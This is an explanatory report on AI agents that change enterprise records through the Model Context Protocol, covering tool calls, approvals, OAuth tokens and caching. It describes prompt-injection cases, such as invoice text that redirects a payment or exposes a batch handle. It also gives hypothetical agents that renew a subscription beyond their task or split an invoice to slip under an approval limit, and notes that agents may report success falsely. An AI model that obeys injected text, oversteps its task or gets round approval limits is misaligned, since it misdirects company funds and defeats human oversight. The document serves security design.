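# AI agents that act on enterprise systems of record through MCP and similar tool protocols: how they work, what they put at risk and what they change

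## Systems of record, agents and the protocol between them

A system of record is the software in which a company keeps the official version of some of its business data, such as who its customers are, what it owes and whom it employs. Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow all sell such systems. For decades, people used these products through screens, and engineers built each connection to other programs separately. Now AI agents use them too. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps in other software to finish a task someone has set it. Agents commonly reach business software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. With the right connection, an agent can look up a customer's address, and it can also change the address, approve leave or pay a supplier.

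### Why a record counts as official

*Is Software Losing Its Head?* (Amble, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defines a system of record as the authoritative source for one domain of business data, which other tools read from and write back to. Customer relationship management (CRM) systems hold contacts, deals in progress and sales calls that staff have logged. Finance departments use enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which hold the ledger, purchase orders, supplier invoices and payments. A human resources information system (HRIS) holds staff records, including contracts, salaries and leave.

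These contents are official partly by convention and partly because of law and audit. A sales manager may have a spreadsheet with a different figure for the quarter, but the company has decided to use the CRM's figure when the two disagree. Amble notes that payroll, accounting and staff data need a single source that the company can defend legally, with tight control over who administers it, and that auditors and regulators take a direct part when a company moves such data to another product. Sales and support data also carry legal risk, because customer files hold personal data and European data protection law imposes duties on any company that exposes them. Amble understates this risk by putting sales and support data at the opposite extreme from payroll, with no regulatory exposure if someone gains access to them.

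A wrong entry in a system of record does so much damage because the record is treated as official. If the weekly payment run takes bank details from the supplier record, a mistake sends money to the wrong account, and there may be no second system to check it against. These products also hold rules. In one of Amble's examples, a sales deal above $100,000 needs a vice-president's approval, and administrators have built that condition into the CRM without writing it down anywhere else. Such a rule applies to an agent only if the product enforces it in the underlying system as well as in the user interface.

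### One request, from the clerk to the ledger

Suppose a clerk in accounts payable asks an agent to pay one supplier's invoices that are due this week. The agent searches the clerk's email for the invoices, checks them against the purchase orders and the supplier record in the finance system, and schedules payment.

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money itself. The program gives it a list of tools, each a named operation with a description and a set of inputs. One tool might search messages by sender and date, and another might schedule a payment given a supplier number, an amount and a day. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the program runs the operation and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

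Model Context Protocol (2024), the first version of the MCP specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them without a person picking each one. It also states that a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call. A copy of the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), has the same wording. In technical standards, a capitalized "SHOULD" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so whether the clerk sees a confirmation box before the payment goes out depends on the product and how the company has set it up.

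The finance system accepts requests from software through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another in a defined format. A request normally has to carry a credential. Under OAuth, the usual standard, the credential is an access token, a string of characters that lets its holder make certain requests for a limited time. Labels on the token, called scopes, limit the kinds of request it allows. One scope might allow reading invoices and another creating payments. Scopes tend to be broad, so a scope for creating payments would not usually restrict them to the supplier, week or amount the clerk had in mind. The token may carry the clerk's own rights or those of an account shared by many people's requests, and what can go wrong depends heavily on which it is.

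MCP sits between the model and the API. The Model Context Protocol documentation divides the work among three components:

- The host is the application that the clerk has open, such as Claude or ChatGPT. It runs the model or connects to it, keeps the conversation, asks for consent and controls which connections exist.
- A client is a part of the host that communicates with exactly one server. The host creates one for each server it uses.
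- A server offers tools and turns each call into a request to the system behind it. It can run on the clerk's own machine or as a remote service, often one that the vendor of the business product operates.

The clerk's job needs one host, two clients and two servers, one for email and one for finance. Under the protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, so the email server never receives what the finance server returned. This separation ends at the host, because the model has to compare material from both servers. A sentence in a stranger's email therefore ends up in the same input as the description of the payment tool.

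### What MCP replaced, and who runs it

Before MCP, a company that wanted an AI application to use a business system wrote an integration for that pair. When Anthropic launched the protocol, it gave this as the reason, saying that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Ten AI applications and forty business systems make 400 possible pairs. With a shared protocol, each application needs a client and each system needs a server, which makes 50 pieces of software in all. MCP standardises how an application finds and calls tools, but it does not define what an "invoice" or a "customer" means inside SAP or Oracle. Somebody still has to write each server and decide what its tools do.

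David Soria Parra proposed the idea for MCP to Justin Spahr-Summers, then a colleague at Anthropic, in the summer of 2024, and the company released it as open source on November 25. The first ready-made servers included Google Drive and Slack but leaned towards programmers' needs, with servers for GitHub and the Postgres database. Business products followed, and Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes servers from HubSpot, Shopify and Atlassian that give Claude written guidance, called skills, along with their tools. Shopify's server lets Claude redesign a merchant's online store from end to end. Carta, which makes software for tracking who owns a company's shares, plans one that will let Claude draft and issue equity from an uploaded document.

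In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. According to the project's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025), the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the protocol's maintainers still make the technical decisions. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say and can veto anyone else's decision. Only they can propose changes to the governance structure, which then need approval from two-thirds of the wider group of core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects. Maintainers hold their seats as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat.

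Vendors of systems of record joined the Agentic AI Foundation at its start, at least as paying members. The founding list includes Salesforce, SAP and Oracle, as well as Okta, which sells the login services that many companies use to control access to such products (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By October 22, 2026, the foundation had 305 members, including Royal Bank of Canada, which had joined in the latest quarter (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

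### How much companies use it

The most quoted measure of MCP's growth is downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 90 million downloads a month in November 2025 and more than 700 million in the 30 days to November 23, 2026. The total since launch has passed 5 billion. A separate tracker in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), updated in mid-November 2026, lists about 656 million downloads for the preceding 30 days from the two main public registries for JavaScript and Python code. The two counts cover somewhat different sets of libraries, but they are close enough to establish the scale of downloads.

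Download counts measure developer activity. An automated build system may download the same library each time it tests a program, so one busy engineering team can add thousands of downloads without any clerk using the library to pay an invoice. Conversely, a finance department might download a server once and call it all year.

Counts of servers have a similar weakness. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 servers on December 5, 2026, but only 24,806 of them named a software package with a readable install count. Ten listings accounted for about 65% of the measured installs. No MCP registry publishes usage, so outsiders cannot tell which of the other 53,334 servers are heavily used and which are abandoned. Some of them may be very busy, since a remote server that a vendor runs for its customers does not need an installable package.

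Tool calls are a closer measure of actual work. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level. It gives no absolute number, and OpenAI was still extending ChatGPT's MCP support during those months, so the starting point may have been low. Claude's own directory listed over 950 servers in July, with millions of daily users, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The most informative figure comes from Honeycomb, a product software engineers use to investigate faults in running systems. Honeycomb said in the July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Those queries are questions put to an engineering tool, and nobody has published an equivalent figure for payments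 scheduled or salaries changed. MCP is plainly the common way to connect agents to software, but it is unknown how much official business data agents change through it.

### The same job done by an employee, a program and an agent

Companies automated invoice payments long before language models, but agents work differently from that earlier software. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of corporate security, compares three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the supplier record, notices anything unusual, and decides whether to pay or ask someone. Conventional software applies the same fixed rules to every invoice and stops when one falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when something is missing.

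An employee, a conventional program and an agent would all make the same payment for a routine invoice, but they respond differently to a case that nobody planned for. Suppose, in OpenAI's example, that invoice processing depends on a subscription to a document-signing service, and the subscription is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and refers it to someone with the power to make it. The conventional program stops. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription would help it finish the job, and try to pay. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the payment could pass every check on the vendor, the amount and the credential. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

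OpenAI uses this example to distinguish access from permission. A valid credential lets the agent reach the payment system, but it does not establish whether a particular payment belongs to the task. The example is only an illustration, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often agents overstep in this way. The clerk wanted an agent because it can carry on where a fixed program would stop, for instance when the supplier has sent the invoice as a photograph in a forwarded email. The fault is hard to remove because the agent relies on the same ability to improvise when it renews the subscription.

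### Hardy's compiler and the billing file

Nobody was trying to mislead the agent in the subscription case, but someone could do so through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in material that a model reads to get the model to follow them. For example, an attacker could add a line to an invoice telling the agent to use a different bank account.

The underlying weakness is much older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy published a short article, *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler also recorded which language features people used and wrote these statistics to a file in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held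 the company's billing records.

Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's permission. The compiler overwrote the billing records with its debugging output.

The compiler acted on two authorities, the customer's when it wrote the output and Tymshare's when it wrote the statistics, and had no way to indicate which one a given write relied on. The failure happened even though nobody had stolen a password and the operating system had applied its rules correctly. A confused deputy is a program, like this compiler, that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a permission that combines a file's name and the right to use it in one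 object. Customers could then give the compiler only files they were entitled to write to, and typing the name of the billing file would have had no effect.

The clerk's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It can schedule payments, and it reads emails to the accounts department from people who cannot. If text in an email redirects the agent, the finance system receives a request with a valid token and no obvious sign that anything is wrong. In one way the agent is harder to protect than the compiler. Outsiders could influence the compiler only through a file name, which a careful programmer could have checked. The agent receives both the clerk's request and the supplier's email as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks the first as an instruction and the second as information.

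Hardy's remedy partly applies to agents. A company could issue the agent a credential that only lets it pay this supplier's open invoices, this week, to the bank account already on file. But someone would first have to translate the clerk's instruction into those limits, and ordinary scopes are too coarse to express them.

That leaves the security question of whether a company can safely let an agent act on its official records with a clerk's authority when a stranger's text may steer it, and where between the email and the ledger something can stop a bad payment. Amble raises a commercial question by asking what remains of a business product once its interface is gone. The clerk in the example never opened the finance system. Its vendor may have lost only a set of screens, while the ledger, permissions and approval rules work as before. Or the screens may have been much of what the customer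 was paying for, and the product itself has to change.

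## How a request becomes a change in a record

Before the clerk's agent can pay a supplier, the MCP client inside the host has to find out which tools the finance server offers. It sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns one entry per tool. Each entry gives the tool's name, its description and an input schema, which specifies the type of each input (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The server may return a shorter list to a caller with fewer rights, so a junior clerk's agent might never see the tool that changes a supplier's bank details.

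The host copies these entries into the text it sends to the model, along with the clerk's request and the emails the agent has found. A model retains nothing from one step to the next, so the host usually sends the entries again at each step.

### From a tool call to a committed payment

Suppose the model has matched invoice INV-881 to a purchase order. It outputs the name of a tool and a value for each input, and the client turns that output into a message like this one:

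```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "schedule_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier_id": "S-2041",
      "invoice_id": "INV-881",
      "amount": 4200,
      "pay_on": "2026-12-11"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
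    }
  }
}
```

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a general format for requests between programs. The `jsonrpc` field gives the format's version, `id` lets the client match the reply to the request, and `method` gives the kind of request. Under `params`, the model supplied only the tool's `name` and the `arguments`. The client added `_meta`, which gives the protocol version and the client's optional abilities. Here the client declares "elicitation", the ability to pass a server's question to the user. The client sends the access token separately, in a header of the web request. The message does not record which email led the model to these values.

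The server must validate the inputs and check the caller's rights. Validation catches a missing supplier number or a date in the wrong format, but not a valid number for the wrong supplier. The server then translates the call into one or more requests to the finance system's API, perhaps one to confirm that the invoice is still open and another to create the payment. The finance system applies its own permissions and rules, such as the amount above which a manager must approve a payment. If these allow the payment, the system commits the change, which means its database permanently stores either all of it or none of it.

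The server's reply has a `resultType` of `complete` and contains text and sometimes structured data for the model. The model then tells the clerk that the payment is scheduled, but this message is weak evidence that the ledger has changed. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a software task and checked the stored result after every run, because an agent that fails without detecting it writes the same message as one that succeeds.

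Failed calls return in two forms. An unknown tool or a malformed message produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. A wrong value, a failed API request or a broken business rule produces an ordinary result marked `isError`, and the client should pass its text to the model so that the model can correct the call and retry. MCP uses this flag both for mistakes the model should correct and for refusals it should accept. Retrying works well for a mistyped date, but it is riskier when the text reads "amount exceeds your approval limit", because the model might split the invoice into two smaller payments to stay under the limit.

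A lost reply is harder to handle because, if the connection breaks after the finance system has committed the payment, the client can't tell whether the money will go out. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision removed the means of resuming a broken reply, and the client has to send the call again under a new `id`. A server that treats the repeat as a new instruction pays twice. The usual protection is idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The finance system in the example could refuse to pay INV-881 twice, but only if somebody builds that check.

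### What the July 2026 revision changed

The call above is complete in itself, but under the November 2025 version of MCP a client first had to perform a handshake, in which it and the server sent each other their versions and abilities. The server could also issue a session ID, which the client had to repeat in every later request. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) notes that the handshake was mandatory but sessions were the server developer's choice. Sessions made servers harder to run at scale, because a vendor with twenty copies of its server had to send each client back to the copy that held its session or give all twenty a shared store of sessions.

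The revision of July 28, 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to process each request independently and infer nothing from earlier ones, even on the same connection. Any copy of the finance server can therefore answer any call. Every request must now carry the protocol version and the client's abilities, and a server must reject a request that lacks either. The sample call in Model Context Protocol's release announcement omits both from `_meta`, so a server that follows the specification would reject it with an error.

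A client can also send its name and version, which are meant for display and logs. Nothing verifies them, so a server that gave extra rights to clients named "Claude" would give them to any program that sent that name.

Tool lists now also have an expiry time. With a `ttlMs` value of 300,000, the client may reuse a list for five minutes before requesting it again. Servers should always return their tools in the same order, because model providers charge less for input that exactly repeats earlier input. The same release tightened the rules for obtaining access tokens and put the tool's name in a header that intermediaries can read.

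Some jobs still need the server to keep information between calls. If the clerk has thirty invoices to pay as one batch, the server can offer a tool called `create_payment_batch` that returns an identifier such as `batch_7f3k`. The model then includes that identifier each time it adds a payment. The Model Context Protocol term for such an identifier is "handle". The protocol treats a handle as ordinary text in a result and an ordinary argument in the next call. For long jobs, an optional extension called Tasks lets the server return a handle immediately, which the client can use to check progress later.

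Under the November 2025 version, a server could tie the batch to the session without giving the model an identifier. The protocol's maintainers report, without giving measurements, that visible handles have worked better than hidden session state because the model can pass them from one tool to another. But the model has to copy the handle correctly, and the handle now appears in the same text as an email from a stranger.

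### Stopping to ask the clerk

A server may need an answer from a person before it finishes a call. Suppose the finance server's developer requires confirmation for any payment above $1,000. When the call for INV-881 arrives, the server returns a result without making the payment. The result has a `resultType` of `input_required`, a question under `inputRequests`, such as "Pay $4,200 to supplier S-2041 on December 11?", and a description of the expected answer. The client shows the question to the clerk, then resends the entire original call with a new `id` and the clerk's answer under `inputResponses`.

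The server usually includes a string called `requestState`, which the client must return unchanged. The string contains what the server needs to continue, so the retry can go to a copy of the server that did not receive the first call. Before July, the server sent its question while the original call was still open, and both sides had to keep the connection alive until the person replied (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*).

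A dishonest client could alter `requestState` as it passes through. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to protect the string cryptographically whenever it affects access or business logic. Servers should also make it expire quickly and tie it to one user and the details of the original call. If it isn't tied to those details, a client could get approval for a $4,200 payment and attach it to a call for $42,000. Even with these protections, the same approved string could arrive twice, so a server that must act only once has to enforce that itself.

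The server can't be sure that a person answered its question, because it receives only an "accept" message from the client, and the specification allows the client to gather answers "from the user or other sources". Even a clerk who sees the question may not read it. A server may send questions only to clients that have declared support for them. If it can't proceed without an answer, it must return an error to any other client, so a finance server that requires confirmation won't work with every host. Supabase, a database hosting company, has said it wants to use the mechanism to confirm the price of a new project or a query that would delete data.

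Developers who built on the Model Context Protocol's May release candidate may need to change the value `inputRequired` to `input_required`, the spelling in the final text. A client must treat an unknown result type as invalid, so a server that uses the old spelling fails when it requests input, and the payment is not made.

### How much one tool should do

Under MCP, the server's developer decides what counts as a tool. A finance server could offer one general query tool, a wrapper around each method in the API, or a few business actions such as `schedule_payment`.

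A general query tool takes up very little of the model's context, because one description covers everything it can do. The MCP specification has an example called `execute_sql`, whose main input is a database query that the model writes. Such a tool can answer questions nobody anticipated, but it can also do anything its credential permits. If the query goes straight to the database, it may bypass rules, such as approval limits, that the product enforces in the software above the database. The tool is therefore reasonable for reading records with a credential that cannot write, but poorly suited to paying suppliers.

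Wrappers around API methods keep the product's own checks in place, and developers can often generate them from the API's documentation. But a product may need many wrappers, and their descriptions take up space in the model's context. GitHub's official MCP server has 44 tools, and four of the five MCP-capable host programs that Alier Forment and colleagues tested sent all 44 descriptions with every request. The fifth, Hermes, sent seven, including two for tools that let the model look up and call the rest. Its completed runs used a median of 70,836 input tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and charge for text), compared with 216,986 for the other programs. The comparison covers only four runs of Hermes and twelve of the others, so some of the threefold difference may have other causes. Hermes still shows that a program can give a model access to many tools without filling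 its context with their descriptions.

A tool that performs a business action can have rules built into it. The `schedule_payment` tool above has no input for a bank account, so the money goes to the account on file regardless of any instructions the model reads in an email. This design is less flexible, because a clerk who needs to pay half an invoice now and half in January can't do so through the tool unless a developer has provided for split payments.

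ServiceNow researchers have measured how much missing tools matter. They ran 729 tasks on ServiceNow, the software development platform GitLab and the ERP system ERPNext, using unmodified, popular open-source MCP servers (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*). With the ServiceNow server's 83 narrow tools, agents completed only 11.5% to 18.5% of tasks, depending on the model. With the GitLab server's 81 tools, they completed 45% to 49%. They did best on ERPNext, completing 55% or more with just seven general tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting any type of record. In one ServiceNow run, an agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it created an unwanted support ticket instead.

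When Bechard and colleagues replaced the catalogue with a single tool that could call any API method, most of the gap between MCP tools and the best alternative disappeared. This is good evidence against large but incomplete sets of narrow wrappers. It is weaker evidence against a few well-chosen business actions, because nobody in the study tried to mislead the agents, and the scoring checked for the requested change but not for unintended ones. A separate audit did find that the agents rarely made unintended writes. For a finance department, broad tools for reading and narrow ones for writing look like the better compromise.

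Even a well-chosen tool can be misused if its description is wrong or incomplete. The `amount` in the example is 4200, which means $4,200 if the server expects dollars and $42 if it expects cents. A schema that specifies only a number allows either. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and counted 3,449 cases in which a description gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 3,093 in which it did not explain what the tool returns. The most common fault was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases, equal to about 73% of the servers. A repeated name causes harm only when one host connects to servers that share it, as the clerk's host might if the email and finance servers each had a tool called `search`. The specification advises hosts to add a prefix to the tool names in that case.

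Descriptions also tend to omit how tools depend on one another. Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, draws on a group of more than ten agents with over 1,000 dependencies between their tools. He argues that a schema should state which tools must be called first, how a call can fail and the limits of what the tool is authorised to do. Google's 2019 format for dialogue systems had a field that marked whether an operation, such as a purchase, made a permanent change. MCP has optional annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, but the server writes them, and clients must not trust them unless they trust the server.

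### The same payment without MCP

The closest alternative to MCP for connecting an agent to a company's finance system is direct function calling, in which the developer writes the tool's schema and code into the application itself. OpenAI brought this method into wide use in 2023. MCP builds on it. The model still outputs a structured call to a tool that the host has described, but MCP adds a standard way for an outside service to publish the description. A company with one agent and one finance system could do without MCP and would have one fewer component to run.

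Another approach gives the agent a terminal, where it types commands or writes short programs that call the API. The host then has to describe only a few tools, because the model learned common commands in training. An agent can also operate the product's screens through a browser, as the clerk would. Bechard and colleagues compared these approaches on the same tasks, with these results for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

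| Agent's access | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | 11.5% | 45.2% | 55.6% | 32.9% | $0.51 |
| Browser | 72.4% | 82.9% | 61.8% | 72.2% | $3.29 |
| Terminal | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |

MCP tools look cheap here because the average cost includes failed attempts. Dividing average cost by success rate gives about $1.55 per completed task for MCP tools, $0.77 for the terminal and $4.56 for the browser. The browser agent also worked through an MCP server, with 21 tools for clicking, typing and reading pages, so the protocol was not what limited the agents with MCP tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) supports this interpretation. On 175 office tasks with suitable MCP tools, agents that searched for the right tool did better than agents with a browser, and at lower cost.

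ServiceNow lets an administrator act temporarily as another user, but this feature depends on the browser session, so terminal agents failed every task that needed it. Browser agents could use it with two clicks. An agent running on the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 with both a terminal and a browser completed 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks, the best result in the study.

Comparisons of MCP with the command line alone have produced conflicting results on token use, and Alier Forment and colleagues help explain why. They gave agents the same task in a private code repository, using seven host programs and five models. In the thirteen cases where the same program and model finished the task both ways, the MCP version used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line version, with a median of 0.93. Three of nineteen runs failed under each method. The choice of host program made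 a more consistent difference, with the program that used the most tokens using about 20 times as many as the one that used the fewest. An often-quoted claim that MCP uses 35 times as many tokens may be accurate for a particular setup, but it does not apply to MCP in general.

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) controlled the comparison more tightly by giving agents identical operations and changing only how those operations were presented to the model. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands in a simulated household, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands in a simulated web shop. The paper also tested a repair method that raised scores by up to 9 points. Once the model has chosen a valid action, the software locks that choice and lets the model correct only how it wrote the call. In payments, this would stop a malformed request to pay S-2041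 from being rewritten as a well-formed request to pay someone else.

The success gap between screens and APIs is also closing. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026) gave the same model the same operations through a screen and through text commands on tasks from four competitions. The results were within four points of each other, and the screen did better in two of the four. One of the tasks, navigation, is very different from bookkeeping. Still, the models in the ServiceNow study date from early 2026, so a finance department choosing today should give less weight to the screen agents' success rates in that study and more to their cost.

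Control is the stronger argument for MCP in a finance department. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) rates the command line higher on setup, speed and cost, but rates MCP higher on security and governance because command-line tools grant their full capability by default, while an MCP server exposes only the operations its developer has declared. This advantage depends on which operations those are, since an unrestricted `execute_sql` tool could let an agent delete every entry in the ledger. Command-line agents can also be restricted, for example with a read-only token that prevents them from making payments.

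### Lists and handles that reach the wrong user

Reusable lists and handles are both safe only if server developers keep users apart.

Each reusable list has a `cacheScope` of either `public` or `private`. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows a shared intermediary to give a public response to any user, even if the server required a login to produce it. Suppose the finance server tailors its list to each caller's rights, but a developer has marked the list public. If an administrator connects first, the company's shared cache stores the administrator's list, and the clerk's agent then receives the description of a tool for changing bank details. The server must check rights on every call to stop the clerk from using that tool. A developer who assumed that people could call only the tools they had seen might have left that check out. If the clerk connects first, the administrator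 gets the clerk's shorter list, and the administrator's agent concludes that the job is impossible.

The same labels apply to resources, the documents or data that a server offers for reading. Mislabeling a resource is worse because the cached response is the data itself, so a salary file marked public could go to anyone who uses the same cache. Ordinary tool results do not carry these labels. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python library by default marks every response private and immediately out of date, so a developer has to choose to share one.

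A handle is unsafe if the server lets anyone who knows it use it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls the resulting attack state handle hijacking. If the finance server numbers its batches in order, an employee who has just created batch 1042 can guess that 1041 belongs to a colleague and ask an agent to add a payment to it. Long random handles prevent guessing, and expiry limits how long a stolen handle works. Neither stops someone who has read a current handle in a log or a shared conversation. To prevent that, the server has to tie each batch to the user who created it, as identified by the verified access token, and reject everyone else.

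Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that text hidden in a support ticket could get an agent to reveal a handle or use a planted one, and describes such a handle as a valid credential. A handle works as a credential only if the server skips the ownership check. The specification calls a handle "a name, not a capability", using "capability" in Hardy's sense. Kale rightly recommends checking the handle on every request, but a smaller risk remains, because the ownership check still passes if hidden text causes the clerk's agent to swap one of the clerk's own batches for another.

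The check also works only if the token identifies the clerk. If every employee's agent connects to the finance system through one shared service account, the server receives the same user identity each time, and every batch appears to belong to whoever is making the request.

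## Whose identity a call carries

For a payment to reach the ledger, the MCP client sends one credential to the finance server, which sends another to the finance system's API. The finance system receives only the server's credential, so its permission checks and its log depend on whose account that credential belongs to. The account could be one that many agents share, the clerk's own, or one that the company created for this agent.

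### Three accounts that could make the payment

A service account belongs to software, not a person. If all of a department's agents use the same one, the finance system applies that account's permissions to every request and logs every payment under a name such as `svc-payables`. A junior clerk's agent can then do anything the account can do. To find out who asked for a payment, an auditor has to match the finance system's log with the logs of the MCP server or the host, if those were kept. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes large companies that went from no MCP servers to dozens within a year, with each team choosing its own authentication. Some servers had none, because their developers considered them internal, and others used a single key for all callers. Working out which employee had used which tool on a given day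 meant reconciling incompatible logs from a dozen systems.

With delegated access, the finance system receives a token whose subject is the clerk. The clerk's usual approval limit applies, and the clerk's name goes into the log. But a log with only that name can't distinguish a payment the clerk entered by hand from one the agent made. OAuth's token exchange standard has a field for this. Under that standard, a program hands in one token and receives another, and the new token can name both the person and the software acting for that person. Decoded, it might look like this:

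```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "clerk-1187",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "https://finance.example.com/api",
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:create",
  "exp": 1796990400
}
```

Here `iss` is the service that issued the token, `sub` is the clerk, `act` is the agent, `aud` is the audience (the one service that should accept the token) and `exp` is the expiry time. The finance system still has to copy `act` into its log. If the log has only one column for the user, the agent's name is lost.

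The company can also give the agent its own identity, with its own permissions and its own name in the log. The OAuth method for this is client credentials, in which the program authenticates as itself and no person has to consent. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends it for background services. An administrator can disable the agent's account without locking out an employee or stopping another agent. But if ten clerks send requests to the same agent, no one can tell from the log which of them made a given request, and the company has in effect gone back to a shared service account.

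When a clerk requests a payment, the best choice is a delegated token that names both the clerk and the agent, because the clerk's limits then apply and the log can record both names. An unattended nightly job should have its own account.

### How the clerk's agent gets a token

In OAuth, an authorization server logs the user in and issues tokens. The finance system's vendor may run it, or another company may. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives this sequence for MCP servers that clients reach over the web:

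1. The client calls the finance server without a token. The server refuses with status 401 and returns the address of a metadata file, usually with the scopes that the call needs.
2. The client reads that file to find out which authorization server the finance server trusts. It then reads the authorization server's own metadata to find its login and token addresses.
3. The client obtains a client ID, which identifies the application to the authorization server.
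4. The client opens the clerk's browser at the login page. Its request includes the finance server's address, in a parameter called `resource`, and a fingerprint of a random secret that the client has just generated.
5. The clerk logs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token, sending the secret itself and the `resource` parameter again. A thief who intercepted the code would not have the secret and could not use it.
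7. The client attaches the token to every request. Each time, the finance server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server.

The audience check in the last step matters because one host connects to many servers. Suppose the clerk also uses a travel-booking server that an attacker has taken over. The clerk's client sends that server a token with every call. If tokens had no audience, the attacker could present the same token to the finance server and act as the clerk. With the check, the finance server rejects the token because its audience is the travel server.

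### Four revisions in sixteen months

MCP had no rules about authorization when Anthropic released it in November 2024, so each developer decided how, or whether, to identify callers. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists the changes since then. The March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth 2.1. The June 2025 revision defined MCP servers as OAuth resource servers, which accept tokens issued by an authorization server, and required the `resource` parameter. The November 2025 revision recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves, the client ID metadata document. The July 2026 revision deprecated the older method, dynamic client registration, and required clients to check which authorization server had answered them.

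Dynamic registration lets any program get a client ID by sending its details to an authorization server. A program can call itself "Claude" when it registers, and the server has little means of verifying the name. With a metadata document, the client ID is a web address where the developer publishes the application's name and the addresses to which the authorization server may return codes. An impostor can copy the name but cannot publish a file on Anthropic's website. The new method also lets a stranger choose an address for the authorization server to fetch, which could be inside a company's private network, so operators have to block private addresses. Dynamic registration still works, and will remain for at least twelve months under the deprecation policy in the Model Context Protocol's list of changes.

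The issuer check prevents an OAuth mix-up attack. The clerk's client may deal with a dozen authorization servers, one of which could be malicious. The client starts a login with the malicious server, which redirects the clerk's browser to an honest one. The clerk logs in there, and the client then sends the honest server's code to the attacker. Under the July rules, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser and compares it character for character with the returned `iss` value. If they differ, the client must not send the code anywhere.

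However, authorization servers "SHOULD" include `iss` but are not required to. If a server omits it and has never advertised that it sends it, the client proceeds anyway, so the attack still works with older authorization servers. The maintainers expect to make `iss` mandatory in a later version, but a Model Context Protocol draft from late November 2026 still only recommends it. Clients must also keep separate credentials for each authorization server and register again if an MCP server switches to a new authorization server.

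Established OAuth practice already covered all of this. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six authorization changes in the July revision and finds no fundamentally new concepts. That is a good reason to trust the design, but it also means that an MCP server from early 2025 may lack protections that other business software had had for years. Dhamsania warns about such servers but doesn't estimate how many there are. He also writes that MCP "never standardized how you prove who's calling", which was true at launch but isn't true of servers that follow the current rules. Authorization is still optional in MCP, however, so a server can let anyone in and still conform to the protocol.

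### Why a server must not forward the clerk's token

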